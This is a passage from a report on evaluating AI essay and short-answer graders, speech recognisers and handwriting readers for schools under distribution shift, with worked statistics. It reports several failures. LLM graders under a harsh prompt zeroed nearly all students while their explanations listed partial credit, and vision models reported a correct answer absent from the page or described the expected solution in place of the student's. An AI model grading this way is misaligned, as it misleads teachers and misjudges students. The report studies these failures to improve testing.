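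A random split still gives a fair estimate for a school that sets the same questions every year, but a misleading one for a school whose teachers write their own.

### The 2013 competition

The ladder became a standard test through SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test language software on shared data. Dzikovska and colleagues organised the 2013 task on grading student answers, which nine teams entered. They adapted the design of the test sets from earlier work by Nielsen and others. Their larger collection, SciEntsBank, has about 10,000 answers to 197 questions from 15 areas of science. For testing, they held back some answers to each training question, all the answers to some other questions, and three whole areas of science.

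In the hardest version of the task, the software had to label each answer as correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or not about the subject. The organisers scored the software with F1, which combines precision and recall. For each label, precision (P) is the share of answers given the label that deserve it, and recall (R) is the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. The figures below average F1 over the labels, with more weight on the common ones.

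| System | New answers | New questions | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS (second entry) | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.434 |
| CoMeT | 0.598 | 0.299 | 0.252 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.471 |
| Simple word-overlap baseline | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.396 |

ETS and CoMeT were among the best systems on new answers, but on new questions both scored below a baseline that mostly counted shared words. SoftCardinality scored lower than both on new answers, but its scores fell very little on new questions and subjects. Its developers emphasized measuring the similarity between two texts. That may explain the result, since a comparison with the reference answer works the same way on any question, but the competition did not isolate the cause. *UKP-BIU* (Zesch, Levy and colleagues, 2013) describes an entry designed to study how features tied to particular words affect scores on new questions and subjects.

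Dzikovska and colleagues report that the best score fell by 0.13 between new answers and new questions, but the two best scores came from different systems, ETS on new answers and SoftCardinality on new questions. A school uses one grader, so the 0.27 drop in ETS's own score is more relevant.

New subjects are not always harder to grade than new questions. The median system scored 0.397 on new questions and 0.422 on new subjects. Scores also depend on which questions end up in each set, and a small set may be unusually hard or easy by chance.

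### Matching an answer to the rubric

These systems are much older than today's language models, but newer graders also lose accuracy on unseen questions. For *ALICE*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) collected 16,572 answers by German students to 112 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. They held back all 3,096 answers to 22 randomly chosen questions and split the answers to the other 90 into 10,781 for training and 2,695 for testing. Experts marked each answer for how well it dealt with the question and, outside mathematics, for its use of scientific concepts and for skills such as reasoning from evidence.

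The study compares two ways of turning a language model into a grader. In the usual one, the model reads the answer and chooses from a fixed list of labels, such as level 0, 1 or 2. In rubric matching, the model reads the answer alongside the description of one level at a time and gives each pairing a score, z. The probability of level j is then

P(j) = e^(zⱼ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ),

where the sum runs over all the levels for that question, and the grader picks the most probable level.

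One question requires two "the more … the more" statements about how to position a solar panel. The rubric gives level 0 for no such statement, level 1 for one and level 2 for two. A student writes that voltage rises as the light shines more directly on the panel and falls as more of the panel is covered. If the grader scored the pairings of this answer with levels 0, 1 and 2 at 0.2, 1.0 and 2.5 (invented figures), the probabilities would be 8%, 17% and 76%, and it would choose level 2.

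The table gives results for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, when both methods received the question, a sample solution, the answer and the rubric. The scores are F1 × 100, averaged with each level weighted equally.

| What the grader marks | Method | New answers | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a whole | Fixed labels | 75.1 | 65.1 |
| | Rubric matching | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| Scientific concepts | Fixed labels | 72.0 | 52.7 |
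| | Rubric matching | 71.0 | 57.8 |
| Scientific skills | Fixed labels | 71.7 | 59.5 |
| | Rubric matching | 71.8 | 65.0 |

On new answers the two methods score nearly the same, so a developer who tested only on those would have little reason to prefer either. On new questions, rubric matching leads by 4 to 6 points, and all four Llama models in the study show this advantage on all three kinds of mark. An older type of model, XLM-RoBERTa-Long, did worse with rubric matching when it received the full text.

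This is probably because a numbered level means something different for each question. A grader with fixed labels learns in training what usually earns a 2, which is a poor guide to what earns a 2 on a new question. In rubric matching, the grader is given the definition of level 2 along with the question. Giving the rubric to a fixed-label grader also helps, though less. Without the rubric, the model in the table scored only 41.0 for concepts on new questions.

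The size of the drop is less certain than it looks in the table. Only two of the new questions are from physics, and 16% of the answers to the new questions are in mathematics, compared with under 6% of the new answers to known questions. Some of the fall in the marks for whole answers may therefore come from the different mix of subjects.

There is much less evidence on larger shifts, such as a new subject, school or year. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, list the test sets that come with six public grading datasets. Three have only new answers, only SciEntsBank has new subjects, and none has a split by school or year. The researchers also trained graders on English datasets and tested them on German and Portuguese ones. Preventing the model's representation of each rubric level from depending on the other levels consistently improved results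 on the Portuguese data. This change stopped the grader from relying on how the levels of the training rubrics related to each other.

### How sure is the drop?

Suppose a district tests one grader on four sets of answers. Each set has 20 answers to each of 30 questions, for a total of 600. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Test set | Accuracy | Drop from new answers | 95% interval, answers treated as independent | 95% interval, allowing for questions |
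|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers | 88% | – | – | – |
| New questions | 80% | 8 points | 4 to 12 | −1 to 17 |
| New subject | 74% | 14 points | 10 to 18 | 4 to 24 |
| New school, new questions | 70% | 18 points | 14 to 22 | 8 to 28 |

The narrower intervals use the usual standard error formula and extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the drop. For new questions, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12/600 + 0.80 × 0.20/600), or 2.1 points.

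That formula assumes 600 separate pieces of evidence. But if a grader misunderstands what a question is asking, it may get most of the 20 answers to that question wrong. Those errors are closer to one piece of bad luck than to 20. The design effect, a correction from survey research, measures the consequence:

D = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between the grader's results on two answers to the same question. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, D is 4.8. The 600 answers are then worth about 125 independent ones, and the standard error grows by √4.8, or about 2.2 times. The drop on new questions could now be nothing at all, while the drops for the new subject and the new school are still clear.

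*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage made the standard error about three times as large.

In practice the district doesn't need to know ρ. It can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data it already has:

1. Draw 30 questions at random from the 30 known questions, allowing repeats, and take all the test answers to each question drawn.
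2. Do the same with the 30 new questions.
3. Work out the grader's accuracy on each sample and subtract.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Drawing single answers instead would make the intervals too narrow. Every sample would contain about 20 answers to each of the same 30 questions, so the intervals would not account for how results could change with a different set of questions. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, includes a bootstrap that draws whole groups.

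Thirty questions is still a small number, so the intervals in the table, though wide, may be too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping, because these errors tend to be underestimated when there are fewer groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against using the standard formulas on small test sets.

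The remedy is to mark answers to more questions rather than more answers to each question. Doubling the number of answers per question to 40 would give 1,200 answers, equivalent to only about 136 independent ones. Spreading the original 600 answers over 60 questions would give the equivalent of about 214, without any extra marking.

Schools need to be treated the same way as questions. If all the answers in the last row came from one school, the interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of school, and results at another school could be quite different.

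To choose between two graders, the district should run both on the same answers and analyze the difference in their scores. If each accuracy has a standard error of 3.6 points and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points, compared with 5.1 if the graders were run on separate sets of answers. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible. It can't make the estimated drop in accuracy from known to new questions more precise, because those two sets have no questions in common.

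### Do prompted models escape the problem?

A school that prompts a general LLM has no task-specific training set that could overlap with the test, so the difference between known and new questions seems to disappear.

ALICE offers some support for this view. On new questions, GPT-5-mini with no training on the task scored 66.1 on whole answers, against 69.5 for the best fine-tuned model. On concepts the two were almost equal, at 59.9 and 60.0. The rubric was again essential, since GPT-5-mini scored only 43.3 on whole answers when the prompt named the levels without describing them. However, Sun and colleagues tested prompted models only on the new questions, so the results cannot show whether a prompted model does worse on those questions than on the others.

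A prompted grader also has something like a training set, the answers used to choose its prompt. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested 523 prompt configurations with 15 models on 631 German answers in economics and medicine. Replacing one human marker with the best-performing combination of model and prompt kept or improved the markers' agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. The result is impressive, but the best of many attempts is partly lucky. If 500 prompts all had a true accuracy of 80% and a school tried each on a different set of 100 answers, the best would score about 91% by chance. Prompts tested on the same answers tend to make the same errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. A school can remove this inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another.

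Many prompts include a few marked answers as examples, and these can come from different questions or subjects than the answers being graded. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combined 14 datasets of essays and short answers and tested three prompted models on them. In one experiment, the five examples in the prompt came from a different dataset than the answers being graded. Agreement with human marks was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The table shows how much agreement changed.

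| Examples from | Answers to grade | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (ASAP 2.0) | Other essays (ASAP-AES) | −5.3% | +9.4% | −96.2% |
| Short science answers | Short English writing tasks | −13.4% | −9.0% | −17.0% |
| Short English writing tasks | Essays (ASAP-AES) | −2.8% | +12.5% | −95.5% |
| Essays (ASAP-AES) | Short answers | −13.2% | −75.5% | −47.2% |

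Unfamiliar examples usually made grading worse, but the effect varied by model. On the ASAP-AES essays, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with examples from outside that dataset, while Llama 4 Scout's scores almost stopped agreeing with the markers'. Differences in scale may be part of the reason. ASAP 2.0 uses a scale from 0 to 6, while ASAP-AES uses several, one of which runs to 60. A model that copied the scale of its examples would therefore give badly wrong scores.

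Mixing scales could also inflate a grader's agreement score. GPT-4o mini reached an agreement of 0.96 on ASAP-AES, but as little as 0.10 on ASAP++, which adds marks for separate qualities to the same essays. If the 0.96 covers all the essay questions together, some of it may come simply from knowing that one question is marked out of 3 and another out of 60. The essays also come from a public competition in 2012, so the models may have been trained on them. Either way, 0.96 is a poor guide to how well the same model would mark a teacher's own essay question.

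### A changed instruction

Teachers can also cause a shift by rewording the prompt. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, using a university computer vision exam with 570 students. Two people independently marked each paper out of 35, and their totals differed by 2.61 marks on average. The researchers measured each model's error as the average distance between its total and the mean of the two markers' totals, and set the acceptable limit at 8 marks.

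They ran 17 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with two versions of the prompt. The neutral version described the model as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. The other described it as a "HARSH" one and added two rules: award the lowest defensible score to work that was incomplete, had bugs or departed from the rubric, and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The harsh version pushed 14 of the 17 models out of the acceptable range. Three of them gave nearly every student zero.

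The two rules made the grading worse. The researchers tested three models with each rule alone, both together and neither. Without the rules, the word "HARSH" changed the error by less than two marks. The rule against partial credit alone made two of the three models stop grading. On the third, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the rule about the lowest defensible score led to an average error of 15.6 marks, compared with 12.9 for the rule against partial credit. Larger models were not reliably less affected.

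Some of the zeros may have come from the models following the instruction to give no partial credit. If a teacher really wants to abolish partial credit, that is a concept shift, and the human markers' totals are no longer the right comparison. But the students averaged about 26 marks out of 35, so such a teacher cannot want zero for nearly everyone. The models also could not run the code, so they could not check whether it worked. And in two sets of results that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the papers with a zero came with a written explanation that listed partial credit.

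A second examination, in machine learning, had 1,038 students and a total of about 65 marks. The harsh prompt made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better. Most models had been too generous under the neutral prompt, so extra severity cancelled part of their error. A department that tested the harsh prompt only on this examination could have concluded that it improved grading, and then used it on the first examination with very poor results. Under the neutral prompt, the models' accuracy on one examination also did not predict their accuracy on the other. The correlation between their errors on the two was −0.07 across the 17 models.

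The strongest commercial models were much less affected. Under the harsh prompt, the average error on the first examination rose from 1.86 to 2.75 marks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5. These errors are all within the acceptable range, but an extra two marks out of 35 would still matter to a student near a grade boundary.

### Training on one exam and grading another

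Habibullah and colleagues also fine-tuned five of the smaller open-weight models on the human marks. They set aside a fifth of the students from each examination for testing. The table shows the average error, in marks, across the five models.

| Examination | No training | Trained on the other exam | Trained on the same exam | Trained on both | Gap between the two human markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
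| Computer vision (35 marks) | 5.54 | 3.57 | 1.90 | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| Machine learning (about 65 marks) | 7.95 | 5.36 | 3.54 | 3.41 | 5.19 |

The harsh prompt barely affected the models trained on both examinations, changing their average error by at most 0.32 marks. These models also appear to do better than the human markers, although the comparison favours the models because the mean of two people's marks is less erratic than either person's. When the researchers compared each model with one marker at a time, the models trained on both examinations still did better than a human marker in nine of ten cases.

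But that success came on the easiest of these tests, in which new students answered the same questions on which the models had trained. For a lecturer who writes a new exam every year, the more relevant column is the one for training on the other exam, where the errors are much larger. For computer vision, they are also larger than the gap between the human markers. Even these figures come from two courses at one university, with three or four questions in each exam, so the large number of students does little to show how the models would grade different questions.

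Next year's exam may resemble this year's more than the computer vision exam resembles the machine learning one. *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (2025) relies on that resemblance by training its graders on similar questions from earlier years. A department with several years of marked exams can check how well this works for its own course by training a grader on all but the latest year and testing it on that year. If the students wrote by hand, the test should use the same kind of scans or transcriptions that the grader will receive in practice, since errors in reading the page will add to errors in marking.

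## Testing on classroom speech and handwriting

Graders and lesson-rating models usually work on text, but classrooms produce speech and handwriting. A speech recogniser first has to transcribe a recording, or a vision-language model (an LLM that also accepts images) has to read a photograph of a notebook. Many tests skip this step. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025), for instance, uses 63 mathematics lessons that people had transcribed and divided by speaker. Its results are useful to a district that pays for human transcripts, but a district that plans to transcribe lessons automatically needs a test that uses classroom audio, because overlapping voices and quiet answers lead to wrong or missing words in the transcript.

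### Word error rate

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recogniser's transcript with a careful human one, called the reference. It then counts the words that the recogniser replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). If the reference has N words,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a child says "it's not four it's five because you add one more", and the recogniser outputs "it's four it's five because you had one more okay". It has deleted "not", substituted "had" for "add" and inserted "okay", so the WER is three errors in ten words, or 30%. All three errors count equally, but only the missing "not" reverses part of what the child said.

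WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions. If a child says "yes" and the recogniser outputs "thank you for watching", one substitution and three insertions give a WER of 400%.

### From adult speech to classroom speech

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares speech recognisers on standard recordings, mostly of adults. Its eight sets of short English recordings include audiobooks, TED talks, meetings and financial calls. As of 27 March 2026, the best average WER on these sets was 5.42%, while Whisper large-v3, an older OpenAI model, scored 7.44%. Researchers have tested versions of Whisper on many kinds of educational speech, so it offers a rough basis for comparison.

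*Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) used it on 292 recordings of lessons in English and German, and measured errors only in the teachers' words. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (Kellert, Harish and colleagues, 2026) used it on online Spanish classes at a university. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) gives results by school grade, and *Arabic Little STT* (2025) covers Arabic-speaking children. *A Comparative Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Errors* (Cao, Ganesh and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 30 middle-school students working in groups, with one microphone on each table.

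| Speakers | Model | WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly adults, standard English recordings | Whisper large-v3 | 7.4% | Srivastav and colleagues |
| Teachers in English-language lessons | Whisper large-v2 | 16.0% | *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* |
| Instructors in online Spanish classes | Whisper large-v3 | 28.2% | Kellert and colleagues |
| Adult learners in the same classes | Whisper large-v3 | 50.9% | Kellert and colleagues |
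| Children in grade 5 | Whisper | 18.7% | *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* |
| Children in kindergarten | Whisper | 84.6% | *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* |
| Arabic-speaking children | Whisper large-v3 | 66% | *Arabic Little STT* |
| Middle-school students in groups | Whisper medium | 84.7% | Cao and colleagues |

The rows differ in language, model version and scoring, so the gaps between them are only approximate. Cao and colleagues averaged the WER of separate utterances, so a one-word reply counts as much as a long explanation. Kellert and colleagues pooled the errors over whole recordings, so long turns count more.

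Newer recognisers do much better. In the Spanish classes, Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe had a WER of 12.8% for instructors and 22.9% for learners, less than half of Whisper's rates. But learners still had about 1.8 times the instructors' error rate, the same ratio as with Whisper. Muse's overall WER of 15.6% is close to its WER for instructors because instructors did most of the talking. A school that wants to analyse what learners say should therefore ask for the learners' WER separately.

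### Age, noise, overlap and dialect

Younger children are usually harder to transcribe. In *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, Whisper's WER fell from 84.6% in kindergarten to 37.5% in grade 1 and 17.5% in grade 4. Insertions, words that nobody had said, made up 47 of the 84.6 points in kindergarten. From grade 6 the WER was higher again, at 22% to 30%, and there were no deletions. The older students' recordings probably come from a different collection, so age cannot explain the whole pattern.

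Comparing children and adults in the same conversations removes some of these differences. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found markedly higher error rates for the children. In its recordings of autism assessments, error rates were higher for children with more severe autism-related behaviours. Among children of similar severity in those recordings, error rates were about the same for those over eight as for younger ones.

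Recording conditions can matter as much as the speaker. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, describes two small studies of preschool classrooms. One had a WER of 12% for adults and 18% for children, and the other had 14.7% and 15.0%. Children and teachers wore microphones that recorded some of the audio. The preschoolers' speech was much easier to transcribe than that of the middle-school students who shared a microphone on a table.

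The effect of noise is hard to isolate in a real classroom because nobody can repeat the same lesson at a different noise level. *SimClass* (2025) instead simulates classroom speech with a game engine and changes only the noise. Louder noise increased substitutions the most, followed by insertions, and hardly affected deletions. However, in an earlier study of real group work that Cao and colleagues describe, WER was around 90% and most errors were deletions, which noise alone probably does not explain.

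Overlapping speech usually comes with noise and distant microphones, so its separate effect is hard to estimate from ordinary recordings. A district can estimate it roughly by asking its transcribers to mark the overlapping words and calculating the WER for those words separately.

There is less evidence on dialect. Srivastav and colleagues include CORAAL, a collection of interviews with speakers of African American English, but average its results with those for financial calls and TED talks. Even a separate figure for CORAAL would not isolate the effect of dialect, because interviews differ from financial calls in many other ways. A better test would record students with different dialects doing the same activity in the same room. Mixing languages also causes errors. Kellert and colleagues found that turns in English, or in both languages, were harder to transcribe than turns in Spanish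 alone.

### Training on classroom audio

A developer can adapt a recogniser by training it on classroom recordings. Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2025), in *From Weak Labels to Strong Results*, did this with recordings from the NCTE collection, which has about 5,000 hours of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. Most of the recordings already had human transcripts, but these were too rough for ordinary training because they left out names and many other words, and their time marks were often wrong by tens of seconds. The researchers therefore had 17 lessons accurately retranscribed, and used 13 for training and four for testing. MPT, in the last column, is another set of classroom recordings.

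| Training data | WER on new NCTE lessons | WER on MPT |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 55.8% | 55.1% |
| Rough transcripts of NCTE lessons | 36.2% | 50.8% |
| 10 hours of accurate NCTE transcripts | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| Rough transcripts, then accurate ones | 16.5% | 25.1% |

Ten hours of accurate transcripts were more useful than thousands of hours of rough ones, but using both worked best. The best model still made about 50% more errors on MPT than on new NCTE lessons, so another district should not expect a WER of 16.5%. Four test lessons are also too few to give a precise figure.

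Kellert and colleagues had 15.6 hours of recordings from matching classes. Training on these recordings reduced the word error rate (WER) of the open model MOSS from 26.5% to 16.4% on seven new sessions, but Whisper's only from 34.5% to 32.3%. Adding larger collections of bilingual conversation or learners' speech from outside the classroom never improved the results. In a stricter test, in which no learner appeared in both the training and test sessions, MOSS's WER fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The seven new sessions may have included some learners from the training sessions, which would explain part of MOSS's larger gain there.

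Training on children's speech is not enough either if the recordings come from a different setting. *RealClass* (2025) found that models trained only on children talking to a tutor did poorly in classrooms, where several people speak and adults do most of the talking.

### Photographs of student mathematics

A printed mathematics benchmark tests whether a model can solve clearly typed problems. Marking a notebook involves both different data and a different task, because the model has to read handwriting and judge a student's solution, so it needs a separate test.

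Routine arithmetic is the easier case. *Seeing the Big Picture* (Henkel, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on scanned worksheets with 288 answers by middle-school students in Ghana. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked 95% of the answers correctly, though it read only 89% correctly. It could do this because about half of the students' answers were wrong, and a misread wrong answer usually still looks wrong. If half of the 11% it misread were wrong answers, and it made no other mistakes, it would mark 94.5% correctly. Its reading errors would still matter if it also gave students feedback on what they had written.

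GPT-4.1, by contrast, read 86% of the answers correctly but marked only 79% correctly. One student reached the right answer, 15, through faulty working. GPT-4.1 read the 15 correctly but marked the answer wrong.

Longer solutions are harder to grade. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) tested three models on photographs of handwritten work from two university courses. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the instructors on 95% of rubric items, but on only 89% for one examination question with five items. If errors on different items were independent, it would have matched the instructors on all five items for only 56% of the answers to that question. Errors from a blurred photograph tend to occur together, so the real share was probably higher.

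Misreading accounted for 87% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors, mostly because of blurred or rotated photographs. In one case, the model transcribed a correct answer that was not on the page. It selected rubric items that did not apply 2.5 times as often as it missed items that did. The photographs were better than many a school would get, since students could check and crop them before submitting.

### Wrong answers are harder to read

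The students who most need help often produce the work that models read worst. The main evidence comes from *DrawEduMath* (Baral, Lucy and colleagues, 2025), which collected 2,030 images of schoolwork, from number lines to calculations, and had teachers describe each image and write questions about it. The questions range from how many triangles a student drew to what mistakes the student made.

Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested 11 models from 2025 on these questions. All of them were more accurate on correct student work than on work with errors. Among student answers to the same problem, the gap was 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper gives no scores for the same models on printed problems, so it does not show how much accuracy they lose on handwriting in general.

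Messier handwriting could have explained the difference, so one of the researchers redrew 336 of the images neatly on a tablet. The models' scores generally improved, but the gap remained. It shrank from 10.0 to 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 5.5 to 4.3 for GPT-5, but rose from 8.9 to 9.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models may be filling in what a correct solution would contain instead of describing the student's work. One question was how many squares a student had drawn to show cups of red paint. The student had drawn 12, but a model answered 9, the number in the correct solution. Across four models, 29% to 35% of the wrong answers about incorrect work matched what most successful students had done. A teacher who relied on such an answer would miss the student's mistake.

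Kellert and colleagues cite research in which speech recognisers similarly replaced learners' unusual forms with standard ones. If a child says "he goed" and the transcript reads "he went", the teacher cannot see the child's error, yet the change adds only one word error to the WER calculation.

Models did worst on questions about whether the work was correct and what errors it contained. Some scored barely above chance on the yes-or-no versions. Giving the models a teacher's description of the image helped, but their scores on these questions stayed below their usual scores on other kinds of question, so reading the images better would not be enough to solve the problem.

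### How errors pass down the chain

A transcription error matters most when it changes a judgement based on the transcript. If a speech recogniser deletes the "not" from "it's not four", a model that detects misconceptions may report one that the child does not have, whereas deleting an "um" would have no such effect.

Running the same judge on accurate human transcripts and on machine transcripts isolates the effect of machine transcription, as long as the recordings, instructions and right answers stay the same. Venkatesha, Bradford and Blanchard (2025), in *Dude, where's my utterance?*, ran a test of this kind on ten groups of three people who were working out the weights of blocks. They used a classifier to detect three kinds of collaboration, such as building shared knowledge, and varied both who transcribed the words and who divided the speech into utterances. They measured success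 by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random utterance with the behaviour above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Human transcript | Google transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Human division into utterances | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Google's division into utterances | 0.740 | 0.679 |

Most of the loss came from the machine transcripts. In the fully automatic version, the lead over chance fell from 0.244 to 0.179, a drop of about a quarter, so Venkatesha and colleagues are generous in calling the results comparable to the human ones. Google's system also merged many utterances when dividing up the speech, reducing their number from 2,482 to 1,824, which makes it harder to tell who did what. The classifier used tone of voice as well as words, so a judge with only the transcript might lose more.

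The damage from these errors depends on the task. Cao and colleagues trained models on human transcripts and then tested them on machine transcripts with a WER above 80%. The models kept 63% to 94% of their performance at detecting whether students were on task, but only 39% to 62% at working out the detailed meaning of each sentence. Adding machine transcripts to the training data improved performance on the first task but not the second. A high WER is therefore not always a reason to reject a system, particularly if the job is to summarise a discussion rather than to quote a student.

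For handwriting, a human description of the page can replace the human transcript. Henkel and colleagues asked four models to mark 150 student drawings as correct or incorrect, first from the image alone and then with an added description. The description raised the models' agreement with expert teachers (κ) from 0.15–0.38 to 0.43–0.47. Two teachers who marked the drawings separately agreed with each other at 0.45. Difficulty in reading the drawings therefore explains much of the models' poor marking. However, a person who describes a drawing has to decide which details matter, and that decision may be part of the marking the models were meant to do.

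Adding another component can also make transcripts worse. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* tried to improve them by filtering out everyone's speech except the teacher's. In the English lessons, the filter raised the teachers' WER from 16.0% to 21.3% because it also removed some of their own words, often short ones such as "okay" and "right".

A district could run the two-transcript test on 200 of its teachers' replies to students' mistakes, with experts labeling each reply by type. These results are invented.

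| | Judge right on machine transcript | Judge wrong on machine transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right on human transcript | 130 | 30 |
| Judge wrong on human transcript | 6 | 34 |

The judge is right 80% of the time on human transcripts and 68% on machine transcripts. If the 200 replies were independent, the standard error of the 12-point difference would be about 2.9 points. Replies from the same lesson are not independent, so the district should estimate the standard error with a bootstrap that resamples whole lessons.

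In the table, 34 of the judge's 64 errors on machine transcripts also occur on human transcripts. A better microphone would probably not help with those, and the district would need a better judge or a clearer rubric. The test is affordable at this scale. Attia and colleagues estimate that accurate transcription costs $150 or more per hour of speech, so ten hours of lessons would cost at least $1,500.

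### Describing the test set

Other schools can use a published result only if they know how closely the test material resembles their own. The table lists what the testers should record.

| | Speech | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ages, languages and dialects; number of speakers and classrooms | Ages; number of students and schools |
| Activity | Whole-class, group or one-to-one talk | Kinds of problem; share of wrong answers |
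| Equipment | Type and position of the microphones | Scanner, phone, webcam or tablet; whether students could retake a photograph |
| Exclusions | Students without consent; unintelligible speech | Blurred, rotated or crossed-out work |
| Right answers | How people made the transcript; treatment of "um" and non-standard forms | Who marked the work and how often they agreed |
| Help for the model | Human division into turns; speaker labels | Cropped images; sample solutions |
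| Scoring | Pooled or averaged WER; separate results for teachers and students | Whole marks or rubric items; separate results for right and wrong work |

Readers of a benchmark score can easily overlook which recordings were excluded. The MyST collection contains conversations between 1,371 students in grades 3 to 5 and a virtual science tutor. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) describes a version that leaves out every utterance on which Whisper large-v2 had a WER above 50%. A low WER on that version would be weak evidence of how well a model handles the children who are hardest to transcribe. Even Cao and colleagues, whose recordings were very difficult, left out 243 of 2,179 student utterances because their transcribers could not make out some or all of the words.

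A model can also score better in a test when people prepare its input. Kellert and colleagues gave Whisper recordings that people had divided into turns, whereas MOSS and Muse worked on longer stretches or whole recordings. A school that runs Whisper on an undivided lesson may get higher error rates than the 28% and 51% in their study.

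## Comparing the model's judgements with those of expert observers

Unlike the answer to a sum, the rating of a lesson can't be checked against a known correct answer, so the best available standard is the judgement of trained observers, who often disagree with one another. A test of a model that interprets teaching therefore has to measure both how well the model agrees with the observers and how well they agree among themselves.

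### Choosing lessons, a scheme and observers

The lessons should come from the kind of classroom where the district will use the model, and they should include some that are hard to follow. Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied Hong Kong kindergartens in *I Code or AI Code*. They looked for clear recordings and preferred classrooms with a single teacher, which ruled out 83% of their videos. A model would probably do worse on the lessons they left out.

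The observers also need a scheme that defines what they are rating. Two schemes are common in this research. The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) covers general qualities, such as classroom warmth and behaviour management, on a scale from 1 to 7. The Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) covers matters such as the teacher's explanations and responses to students' errors, on a scale from 1 to 3. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) cites a comparison of 16 observation systems in six countries, which found that they differ in what they count as good teaching. Moving from one scheme to another is therefore a concept shift, and a model that agrees with CLASS observers may disagree with observers who rate the same lessons using a different scheme.

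The observers need training too. Fong and colleagues' eight raters took a two-day course, practised on two sets of five videos with feedback after each, and then rated the other 77 videos, with two raters per video. The lessons in Hardy and Kim's study had ratings from 63 MQI raters and 19 CLASS raters, and the original project kept checking the raters' accuracy after they qualified. Trained observers still differ, however. *Lecture Board Readability* also cites a study in which 1,324 trained evaluators each rated four short videos. They were accurate as a group, but individuals varied considerably.

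A district should therefore have at least two observers rate each lesson without seeing each other's ratings or the model's. It should also choose its prompt using lessons from teachers who are not in the test.

### Agreement beyond chance

Simple accuracy is a poor measure of agreement when most of what a teacher says belongs to one category. Suppose, as an illustration, that an observer finds 100 utterances among 1,000 in which a teacher asks students to explain their reasoning. A model given the same task finds 75 of them, so its recall is 0.75. It also flags 59 other utterances, so its precision is 75/134, or 0.56.

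| | Observer: move | Observer: no move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: move | 75 | 59 | 134 |
| Model: no move | 25 | 841 | 866 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model and the observer agree on 916 utterances, or about 92%. But a model that never flagged anything would agree with the observer on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the model and the observer used each label as often as they did, but at random. Here pₑ is 0.1 × 0.134 + 0.9 × 0.866, or 0.793, and κ is (0.916 − 0.793)/(1 − 0.793), or about 0.59. The model that never flags anything has a κ of zero.

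Now suppose the district uses the same model in schools where only 2% of utterances contain the move, and its error rates stay the same. Among 1,000 utterances, 20 contain the move and the model finds 15. It also wrongly flags about 64 of the other 980, based on its false positive rate of 59/900, or 6.6%. Precision falls to 15/79, or about 19%, so a coach who looked up the flagged utterances would find that about four out of five were mistakes.

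This is a label shift, because the move has become rarer but looks the same when it occurs. Accuracy rises to 93%, while κ falls to about 0.28. Because κ depends on how common the move is, comparing a model's κ with that of human observers is unreliable when the two come from different sets of lessons. Both should be calculated from the same lessons.

### Six leading models and six teaching moves

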